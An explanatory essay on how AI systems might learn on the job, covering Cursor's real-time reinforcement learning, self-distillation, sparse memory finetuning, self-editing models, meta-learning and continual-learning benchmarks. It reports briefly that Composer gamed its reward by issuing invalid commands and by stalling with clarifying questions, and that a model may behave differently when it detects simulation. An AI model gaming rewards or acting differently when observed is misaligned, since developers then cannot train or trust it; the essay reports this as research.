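To pass a lesson from one client on to every copy of an AI video editor, the developer has to train it into the weights the copies share. A developer that did this constantly, using the model's own work as training data, would have something close to an AI that learns on the job.

### From a day's work to a new version

Take the coding agent that spent forty minutes discovering that its billing tests needed a database. Suppose the developer wants the model itself to learn from this, so that it checks for such things without a note. The developer then has to:

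1. Collect records of what the agent saw and did. Customers may refuse, and the records soon go out of date, because each update changes how the model behaves.
2. Decide which attempts succeeded. The billing tests do this for the agent, but most work has no such tests.
3. Turn the records into training data. The agent tried many things in its forty minutes, and training should encourage only the ones that helped.
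4. Update the weights without erasing older abilities.
5. Check the new version for damage. Tests can find only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to look for.
6. Release it and start collecting again.

In most jobs the second step is the hardest. Training needs a learning signal, meaning information about which behaviour to make more likely, and people seldom provide one. A client who takes the finished episode and never replies may have been happy with it or may have hired someone else. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) started with about 20,000 real chatbot conversations but could not use about 6,000 of them because the user never sent a second message.

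### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent called Composer, runs all six steps, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in the company's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). Cursor had first tried the approach on Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion a user accepted or rejected served as feedback.

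Each training cycle for Composer starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and tests the result. If nothing important has got worse, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data come from the model being trained or one almost identical to it. Even so, the rewards are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of them to improve the model.

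The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. If users had been keeping 80 edits in every 100, they would now keep about 82. This gain is useful for a product but much smaller than what a new employee learns in six months. Most of Composer's ability comes from earlier training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, for example, builds on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

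Coding suits this kind of learning because most users respond within an hour of an edit, and the editor can record whether they kept it. Developers can also give a model a lot of practice before release, since a simulated computer behaves much like a real one. People are harder to simulate, which is Cursor's main reason for training on real sessions. Federico Cassano, who leads research there, told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is simulated and then behaves differently.

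Good evidence can still produce bad lessons. Suppose a success earns one point and a failure costs one. On a task where the model succeeds one time in ten, an honest attempt earns on average

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.

Cursor used to discard any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so invalid commands received a reward of 0. Composer therefore learned to issue them on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. At another point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

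Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who need working code will complain. But users complain only about faults they notice, so an edit with a hidden security hole may stay in the code for years and wrongly count as a success.

### Learning to act without the hint

A reward also doesn't show what the model should have done instead. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) points out that the same is true of feedback from an agent's surroundings, which shows what an action led to but not which action would have been right. When the billing tests fail, the agent learns that something is wrong, but not that it should start the database.

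Language models often do better once somebody gives them a hint, and self-distillation uses this. It trains a model to act without the hint as it did with one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave one model two roles. As the student, it answers a request x by itself. As the teacher, a slowly updated copy of it reads the same request along with an expert's worked example, c, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token of the student's answer. Training then reduces the gap between them,

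D = KL( π(y|x) ‖ π(y|x, c) ),

where π(y|x) is the student's probability of giving the answer y and π(y|x, c) is the teacher's. (In practice, the team got the best results with the two the other way round.)

This is a kind of context distillation, but the student practises on its own answers, so the teacher corrects mistakes the student makes. The teacher also stays fairly close to the original model. On a test of choosing software tools, a model with seven billion weights got 42% right alone and 100% right with a worked example. Its KL divergence from its usual behaviour was 0.68 with the example, compared with 1.26 after ordinary fine-tuning on the examples. The smaller shift should mean less forgetting, if the pattern in *RL's Razor* holds.

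In these experiments, the model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn, and kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next one. The model also learned about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions about them fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80%.

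The method took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and models still lost some older abilities. A model with three billion weights did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, because the model made poor use of the examples. The method beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points at seven billion weights and by seven points at 14 billion, which is encouraging for larger models. But Shenfeld and colleagues had trouble teaching a model a very different way of working, such as reasoning step by step when it hadn't done so before. *iSDFT* (2026) also objects that the method treats the teacher's behaviour as the complete solution, which favours plasticity over stability as far as possible and would let a misleading hint do its full damage.

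Somebody also has to write the worked examples. Related methods use hints that are easier to get, and *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) lists correct answers and error messages among them. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* uses whatever happened after an action, even if the action failed. The billing agent's forty wasted minutes would then be useful training data too. The teacher would assess each early move with the failed test results as input, and training would make the poor moves less likely.

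### Changing a few slots in a million

Besides choosing a gentler training target, as self-distillation does, another way to limit forgetting is to restrict which weights can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which one layer was a memory of a million slots. The model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token, so training on a new fact can leave the others unchanged.

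Some slots, though, do general work such as grammar, and training on those would damage everything. The researchers therefore looked for slots that the new material used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. They scored each slot i by

score = (uses of slot i / uses of all slots) × log( (N + 1) / (n + 1) ).

The first part counts how often the new material uses the slot. N is the number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is how many of them use the slot. Suppose two slots each account for 1% of the uses in the new material. If one appears in 999 of the ordinary batches and the other in only nine, their scores are about 0.00001 and 0.046, so the second scores some 4,600 times higher. The system trains only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main experiment, and freezes everything else.

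The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% using an adapter and 89% using full fine-tuning, for about the same amount of new learning. Learning one fact, the length of a swimmer's ban over a drugs test, required changing only 25 slots.

The original method requires a model built with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added these layers to existing models and again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. Both studies taught facts, which an agent could simply look up. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and want to try the method on coding agents that improve with experience. It may work less well there, because a habit like checking the environment before blaming the code might depend on weights all over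 the network, whereas a fact like a swimmer's ban fits in a few memory slots.

### Models that direct their own updates

People design the training in all of these methods, but with SEAL, the method behind the "dreaming" in Google's sleep experiments, the model makes some of the decisions. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage and write a "self-edit", a list of facts that follow from the passage. As in dreaming, they rewarded the model when training a copy of it on the self-edit helped the copy answer questions about the passage.

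As in Google's later tests, this worked much better than training on the passages themselves. The model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 46.3% it got with study material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second experiment, a small model chose the settings for test-time training on eight easy ARC puzzles, and practice at choosing raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved this way.

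SEAL had no protection against forgetting, and the model gradually lost earlier passages as it learned new ones. It is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each takes two to three hours if the tests run one after another. Every passage also needs a ready-made set of questions and answers, so the problem of the missing learning signal remains. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but hadn't tried it.

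*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL's model chooses only the training data and some settings. An ordinary training program still changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training program. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and let it write code to change its own weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times to compare versions. Before it submitted a change, the researchers' software tested the change on problems the model hadn't used.

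In five of eight sessions, the model withdrew its changes or made none. The best of the other three sessions raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Over eight attempts at each problem, the edited model gave 439 correct answers where the original had failed, but missed 182 that the original had answered correctly.

The model had found that many of its answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, so its edit raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of a certain type. According to the model's explanation, this made the layers forget earlier text faster, so that its reasoning got stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The model got better at finishing its answers, but there is little sign that it learned any mathematics. The edit was tested only on mathematics, so it could have harmed other abilities without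 the tests detecting it.

Each session also started from the original weights, so the eight sessions did not build on one another. Smaller models failed completely. The version with nine billion weights submitted a change that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, after testing it only on problems it already got wrong. Frontier models are much more capable than Qwen3.5-27B and may do better, but the experiment depends on practice problems with known answers, as SEAL does.

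### Work that nobody marks

Ordinary conversation is a harder case, since it has no tests and no answer key. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the user's next message as the hint. In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it should have said only yes or no. The researchers show the model this complaint and recalculate the probability of each token in its original reply. The learning signal for a token is

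A = log( probability with the complaint / probability without it ).

If the probability of the comma after "YES" drops from 0.8 to 0.1, A = log(0.1/0.8) ≈ −2.1, and training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, A is about +0.6, and training makes it more likely. Neither update requires anyone to grade the reply.

The team trained several models on the 14,000 usable conversations, which other people had held with older OpenAI models. These are the scores for two of them:

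| Test | Qwen3-4B before | after | Qwen3-8B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| Following exact instructions | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Hard mathematics and coding prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| Creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| Knowledge | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The larger model improved a little at everything. The smaller one became much more helpful by this measure but got worse at hard mathematics and coding. These gains came from conversations that companies would normally not learn from. The signal reflects what the user wanted, though, so it works well for dry captions but poorly for medical advice, where a patient may be pleased with a wrong answer.

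*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one system for both kinds of work. A separate model judges each of an agent's actions by what happened next, such as a test result, an error message or a reply from the user. It votes on whether the action was good, bad or neither, and writes a hint if it finds a usable correction. For example, "Thanks, looks good" produces only a vote, while "you should have checked the file first" produces a vote and a hint. The agent matched users' preferences after about ten sessions, faster than agents that relied on memory or skill files. However, the users were simulated, and Cursor found that people were the hardest part to simulate.

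The training methods have therefore carried over from checkable work to ungraded work, at least in small experiments. There is much less evidence that skills learned on one kind of work carry over to another. Cursor measured whether Composer got better at programming, but not whether months of feedback on code made it better at editing anything else. An AI video editor could learn from its clients' complaints in the same way as these chatbots. Viewing figures would be harder to learn from, because it would take many episodes to tell whether low figures were due to bad editing or a dull guest.

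## Whether one general mechanism could supply every form

Researchers designed most of the methods described so far by hand, each for one part of the problem. A more general approach is to let training find the learning method. The developer would set a single goal, such as doing a job well over a whole career. To reach it, the system would need memory, skill, personalization and protection against forgetting. If this worked, one advance could supply all four. There is some precedent. Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Continually Learn* that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning once researchers had enough data and computing power.

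### A loop inside a loop

Meta-learning, or training a system to learn better, uses two loops. In the inner loop, the system starts from an initial state and learns from one or more tasks. In the outer loop, a training program scores how well the system learned and adjusts it to improve the next round of learning. After thousands of rounds, the developer stops the outer loop, and the system keeps running the inner loop on new tasks.

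*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used this approach to train a network to play rows of slot machines. Each machine paid out with a fixed but unknown probability, so a good player had to try enough machines to find one that paid out often without wasting too many pulls. At every step the network received its last action and the reward. Its internal state carried over from step to step within a row and was reset before the next row. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, running as the outer loop, adjusted the weights to increase the total winnings. After this training the weights stayed fixed, and the network learned about each new row only through changes in its internal state.

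With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network won 83.5 times on average. Random play won 49.9 times, and the Gittins index, a strategy mathematicians designed for such problems, won 82.8. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 439 times and the Gittins index 464. The team then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy, and it did as well as the original. So the network was capable of a better learning method than the one the outer loop had produced.

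The same approach worked in small mazes, where the network received only images and had to find a hidden target. Successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, although the network sometimes forgot the target's location and searched again. None of this tested catastrophic forgetting, because the network's memory was cleared before each new task.

### Making forgetting count

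Javed and White (2019), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, applied the two loops to forgetting. They split a network into a first part that turned an image into a list of numbers and a second part that used those numbers to name the image. In the inner loop, only the second part learned. It trained on one image at a time, finishing each class before starting the next. The outer loop then adjusted the first part so that the network did well on both old and new classes after this training.

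They tested it on handwritten characters from many alphabets, using characters that the outer loop had never seen. These are the scores after the network learned 50 characters one after another:

| How the network learned | Standard network (%) | Ordinary pretraining (%) | Meta-learned first part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 4.6 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 5.1 | 18.7 | 64.4 |
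| With simple replay, 200 stored images | 52.6 | 36.7 | 68.2 |

Elastic weight consolidation did not improve the meta-learned network, and replay improved it only a little. The outer loop also produced a sparse representation, in which any one image activated about 4% of the units but every unit responded to some image. This resembles pattern separation in the hippocampus, although Javed and White had not made it a training objective.

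Beaulieu and colleagues added a second network that turns down parts of the first, depending on the image. This determines which units take part in an answer and which weights change during learning. Their system, ANML, learned 600 characters in sequence from 15 images of each, and then named 63.8% of new images correctly. It scored 71% when it saw the same training images in shuffled order, so learning in sequence reduced its accuracy by only about a tenth. Javed and White's method scored 18.2% on this test, or 44.2% when only its last layer could change. However, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) note in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* that it matched ANML after a bug fix.

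Irie and colleagues also showed how much depends on the goal of the outer loop. They trained a network that rewrites its own weights as it reads examples. When the outer loop scored only how well the network learned each task, the network learned to forget. After a second task, its accuracy on the first fell to about 20%, no better than guessing among five categories. The network kept the first task when the score also included this:

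score = error on A after learning A + error on B after learning A and B + error on A after learning A and B.

The one-weight network makes the reason clear. Suppose it has to learn two tasks, with right answers 1 and 3, in random order, and takes one training step on each. The outer loop chooses the starting weight and the learning rate, η. If only the first two terms count, the best choice is η = 0.5, which moves the weight all the way to the newest answer and leaves an error of 4 on the older task. With the third term, the best starting weight is 2, and the total error is

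(1 − 2η)² + 2 + 32η⁴,

which is lowest at η = 0.25. The network now learns each task less completely, and its final error on the older task is about 1.6. The outer loop made it more cautious because forgetting had a cost.

After further training on sequences of five tasks, the self-modifying network scored 84.3% on the class-incremental version of Split MNIST without storing any old images. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, scores about 20% on the same test. However, unlike elastic weight consolidation, the network had first practised on many other small classification problems.

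These results make it harder to choose between one breakthrough and several. ANML was trained on one objective, but it ended up with separate parts for recognizing an image and for controlling what to change. A single training method could likewise produce several mechanisms in the same system, as evolution did in the brain.

### Language models as a precedent

In-context learning is the best reason to think that this could work on a large scale. Developers trained language models to predict text, and the models could then match a writer's style, sort customers' questions and translate from an unfamiliar language, all from material in the prompt and without a separate method for each task. Irie and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model in training is given the right answer immediately after each guess and, when the text is varied, predicts better if it uses what came earlier.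 In their account, pretraining acts as an outer learning loop and reading a prompt acts as the inner one.

In-context learning has its own form of interference, though. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) explains that when a prompt contains several tasks in a row, earlier tasks affect the model's answers to later ones, sometimes making them worse. Models are also poor at learning by trial and error unless developers train them for it.

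In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to learn from its earlier attempts at a task. Their method, ORBIT, gave Qwen3-8B three attempts at each of many puzzles from five games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and Blackjack. The record of earlier attempts stayed in the context window. The reward was the number of successes across all three attempts, so a failed first attempt could still raise the reward if it revealed something useful. They then froze the model and tested it on two games it had not practised. Training raised its third-attempt success rate from 22% to 55% at finding a way through a maze, and from 27% to 59% at Mastermind, a code-breaking game. Training on the same five games with one attempt at a time raised the maze rate to 45% but lowered the Mastermind rate to 21%.

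ORBIT therefore taught something about learning that carried over to other games. But each lesson only had to last three attempts, because the whole record had to fit into about 32,000 tokens. Other researchers are extending the idea. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a neural memory and succeeded more than half the time on simulated robot tasks held back from training. *Meta-TTL* (2026) trains an agent to rewrite its own instructions between attempts. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to store a stream of text in its weights, so that it can answer questions after the text is gone.

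*MetaClaw* (2026), the most job-like of these tests, combined two mechanisms, skill files and weight updates. It gave agents 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays of editing files and writing short programs. Skill files alone improved accuracy by up to about a third. The two together raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 21.4% to 40.6%. A system that relied on one mechanism would have to match that result without skill files.

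### Two programmes that expect one learner

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, his former student and the Javed of the 2019 paper, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns is an approximation that goes out of date unless the agent keeps learning. Sutton objects to the term "continual learning" on the grounds that until recently nobody imagined any other kind.

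Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets a network's least useful units. The published evidence doesn't establish this, because Dohare and colleagues tested the method against loss of plasticity, not forgetting. Javed and White came closer to a cure, but their method needed a separate meta-training phase before continual learning began. They called removing that phase an important next step and reported that periodically retraining the first part of the network on recent data looked promising. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, but no existing system comes close.

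Steven Byrnes also expects continual learning to come from a single learning algorithm, similar to the one he thinks the brain runs. His best examples are people and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with random weights and no human games to copy, and each thing it learned helped it learn the next. Byrnes thinks that people who hope to get this kind of learning from longer context windows are confusing keeping track of information with building new knowledge, because a 15-year-old with excellent notes still can't replace a 35-year-old expert.

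Byrnes has an argument for why language models can't pick up this ability by imitation:

1. Take a program that learns an Atari game from scratch by changing its weights a million times. Train a transformer to predict what the program does at every stage, from hopeless to expert.
2. Freeze the transformer and let it play. To go on improving as the program did, it would have to reproduce the effects of all those weight changes.
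3. Its own weights can't change, so it would have to do this entirely within its temporary activity, for a learning algorithm quite unlike its own.
4. No practical transformer can do that, so the only way to find out what the program would have learned is to run the program's own learning algorithm.

Byrnes accepts that an imitator with unlimited computing power could succeed, and that real models can imitate short stretches of learning. A language model might sound like someone who has studied a new subject for a month, but it couldn't go through years of study in a field that doesn't exist yet.

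Byrnes doubts that an imitator with frozen weights can learn as well as what it imitates, but Duan and colleagues produced one by training a network to copy the Gittins strategy for slot machines. However, a slot-machine player needs to remember only how often each machine has paid out, which fits in a network's temporary activity, while the Atari program's knowledge fills an entire network. Step 3 is therefore about capacity, and the limit will move as context windows and neural memories grow. Current models already fall short of their capacity in one respect. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) had models read long walks around an invented grid. Most of the leading models could predict the next step well, but models did poorly when a task required them to use what they had learned about the grid.

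Another reply is that the weights don't have to stay frozen. In a discussion of the argument, one commenter suggested repeatedly letting a model learn something in context and then training the result into its weights. Byrnes answered that such a system might or might not work, but the learning would then come from the program that updates the weights. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it greatly narrows what the argument rules out. Google's sleep experiments, self-distillation and Cursor's five-hour cycle all update weights, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

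Ryan Greenblatt gives a different reason to expect continuity with current methods. Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree. If Greenblatt is right, engineers may already have the general mechanism and need only improve it.

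### Impossible or only difficult

Opponents of a single solution have three main arguments, and none of them shows that it is impossible.

A learned learning method is only as general as the tasks used to train it. Irie and colleagues added their self-modifying layers to a pretrained vision model. The resulting model scored 68% on a simplified version of a standard test, while the best hand-designed methods scored 84% to 87% on the full version. It had trouble with some of the image sets even when it had nothing else to learn. In the slot-machine team's maze experiments, the network's second attempt took no longer than its first in 92% of mazes of the size it had trained on. In larger mazes, that figure fell to 71%.

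The remedy seems to be more varied training. A version of the self-modifying network trained on three image collections did better overall than one trained on two, and ORBIT improved at two games after training on only five others. For an AI video editor, however, each training task would be a whole job, with months of work and a record of how it turned out, and nobody has collected thousands of those.

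The second argument is about computation, since every step of the outer loop requires a complete run of the inner loop. Beaulieu and colleagues wanted a system that could make 9,000 updates without forgetting. Making that many inner updates for each of their 20,000 outer steps would have required 180 million updates, and tracing the effect of each starting weight through 9,000 updates was beyond their hardware and methods. Instead, they made 20 updates on one character in each inner loop, then tested the network on that character and a random sample of others. This required 400,000 inner updates in total, and the resulting system could still handle a sequence of 9,000.

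So a short inner loop can prepare a system for a much longer one, at least when the long one consists of many similar pieces, but careers are less repetitive. If the outer loop needed 20,000 six-month runs to train the video editor, that would be 10,000 years of work. Computers could run many of these at once and faster than real time, but only with simulated clients, and Cursor's experience suggests that simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones. Byrnes adds that researchers have seldom used outer loops to search openly for new learning algorithms, because testing each candidate takes so many resources. In ANML, for example, the outer loop set millions of weights, but the inner loop still used gradient descent, which people had designed.

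The third argument comes from a theorem, known as "no free lunch", that no learner is best on every problem. Suppose a system has seen three of four cards and has to guess whether the last is red or black. If every arrangement of colours is equally likely, the last card is as likely to be red as black whatever the first three were, so every method of guessing is right half the time. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the past is no guide to the future. A learner for human jobs needs to succeed only in this world, where film editing, accounting and chemistry have much in common. People can learn all three, so the theorem can't rule out a general learner that is good enough.

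### Separate steps in quick succession

A single mechanism would not necessarily produce every ability at once. In-context learning, for example, came from one training objective but has been improving for years. Conversely, separate mechanisms could arrive so close together that the effect is much the same as a single breakthrough.

Daniel Kokotajlo expects something like this. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, developers first learn to update their models every month, then every week, then every day. In the middle of 2027, with AI doing much of the research, they find a more principled method. Kokotajlo now thinks this will take longer but still expects the same pattern. Replying to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that AI systems could solve continual learning by speeding up ordinary research, without first being able to learn as people do. If the problem would take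 10 to 20 years at the current pace, and AI automates nearly all the coding within a few years, then the last 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3.

Suppose memory, personalization, protection against forgetting and general skill learning would arrive after 2, 4, 7 and 10 years at today's pace. If research becomes five times as fast after the second year, they would arrive after 2, 2.4, 3 and 3.6 years. The mechanisms would still be separate and come in the same order, but the last three would appear within 15 months of one another, and testers would have only months between one and the next.

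Kokotajlo also argues that a company's AI systems could learn quickly as a group even if each learned slowly. They might need a thousand times as much experience as a person to master a job. But if 20,000 copies were collecting that experience, while others built training environments from it, the group could learn the job 20 times as fast as one person. This would use only the kinds of training companies already do. It would fail for skills that nobody can practise in thousands of places at once, such as Kokotajlo's example of winning a war.

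Patel originally objected to this view partly because AI companies were paying, in late 2025, for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. Patel argued that the companies would have little reason to teach office skills one by one if they expected automated researchers to solve learning soon. This is weak evidence because, as Patel granted, teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it on the job.

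METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used internal data from Anthropic to estimate the speed-up directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the difference probably came from AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. A twofold speed-up would shorten Kokotajlo's 5 to 15 years to 2.5 to 7.5. In the example above, the four abilities would arrive over four years instead of 19 months.

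The words "well-specified" matter because continual learning includes both tasks with checkable results and open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on these two kinds of task. An automated researcher can test and score a new defence against forgetting in an afternoon, so that work could speed up a great deal. Finding out whether an AI video editor has learned a client's taste after six months takes six months, unless someone builds a trustworthy simulated client. Faster research might therefore bring some abilities much closer together but leave general learning on the job well behind.

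## Measuring how well language models and agents learn over time

Most AI benchmarks can't show whether a model learns, because testers reset it before each problem. Suppose a coding agent fixes 80% of a series of bugs, whether or not testers wipe its memory before each one. That is a good score, but the agent learned nothing from the series. A second agent that fixes 50% with its memory wiped and 65% when it keeps its experience did learn, though it is still the worse programmer.

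The usual measure of this is the gain:

gain = score with accumulated experience − score of the same system starting fresh

The first agent's gain is 0 and the second's is 15 points. To compare systems that start at different levels, researchers can divide each system's gain by the largest gain possible for it. The second agent could have gained at most 50 points, so its normalized gain is 15/50 = 30%.

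An agent can have a positive gain and still forget what it learned earlier, so testers measure retention of old tasks separately from transfer to new ones. Hu and colleagues used backward transfer to measure the first and forward transfer to measure the second.

Average scores can hide forgetting even when testers retest earlier problems. Suppose an agent once solved problem A but not B, and now solves B but not A. Its average change is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures forgetting separately, as the drop from the best earlier result on each problem, which averages (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 in this example. Many of the memory methods tested in the paper improved accuracy while forgetting a significant amount.

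### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the data company Snorkel AI, is the most thorough test of gain so far. It gives agents a series of related problems in each of six domains. Each series has a hidden structure that an agent can work out from experience but could not have learned in training. In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa explained that a series of old exam questions wouldn't work because solving one problem from a mathematics contest hardly helps with the next.

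In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for one product group and in dollars for the others. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers what the columns mean needs fewer queries. After question 20, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned is no longer true.

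The last column of this table gives the best normalized gain any system achieved on each series, calculated from the totals in the paper.

| Series | Problems | What an agent can discover | Best gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth patterns shared by three stores | 75 |
| Querying a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean | 44 |
| Mapping radio channels | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 38 |
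| Fixing bugs in two code libraries | 19 | Where the main code is and how to test it | 27 |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival, across five studies | 16 |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | 7 |

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems, all with frozen weights. The simplest kept its whole history in the context window. Others kept a notepad or used a memory program, either Mem0, which saves facts and fetches the ten most relevant, or ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, summarized their history as it grew.

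In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same twelve systems. A score of 0 means a system did as well as GPT-5.4 starting fresh each time, and 100 is the maximum.

| Memory and model | Score | Gain (%) | Gain in the June paper (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 30 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18 |
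| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 24.1 | 23.9 | 39 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.3 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 50 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 18 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 32 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 14 |
| Full context, Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 8 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 63 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 14.6 | 27 |
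| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 13 |
| Full context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7.6 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 15 |

Every system learned something on average, but even the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context works better than dedicated memory systems. That is clearly true of ACE, which cost the most and gained little. It is less clear for Mem0, which gained at least as much as full context did with the same model and cost no more. The differences among the top systems are also within the margin of error.

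The series may be too short for memory systems to help much. A context window can hold most of the history of 40 database questions, but not that of several years in a job. Asawa raised this in the talk, wondering whether in-context learning would do worse over hundreds or thousands of problems.

### How the agents went wrong

In the sales series, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year, with sales reaching 580. The agent let the latest result outweigh everything it had seen before, whereas a sensible forecaster would have settled somewhere between the two forecasts.

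Another agent made the opposite mistake. By the fifteenth problem in the disease series, it had seen several studies that measured different traits in their patients. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups, 28 of which depended on traits that earlier studies had measured but the current one had not. The agent decided that these 28 groups belonged to "a different study schema", gave them all the same estimate, and received almost no credit for them.

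In the database series, systems often kept wrong early beliefs even after being told that their answers were wrong. Asawa suggested in the talk that an agent may have more trouble revising something it has already written in its notes. If so, a memory system could make an agent perform worse when its job changes.

### What there is to learn

A system's gain also depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) varied this overlap in coding, online research and language tasks. In its controlled sequences, a system could reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks in later ones, which ordinary sequences did not guarantee.

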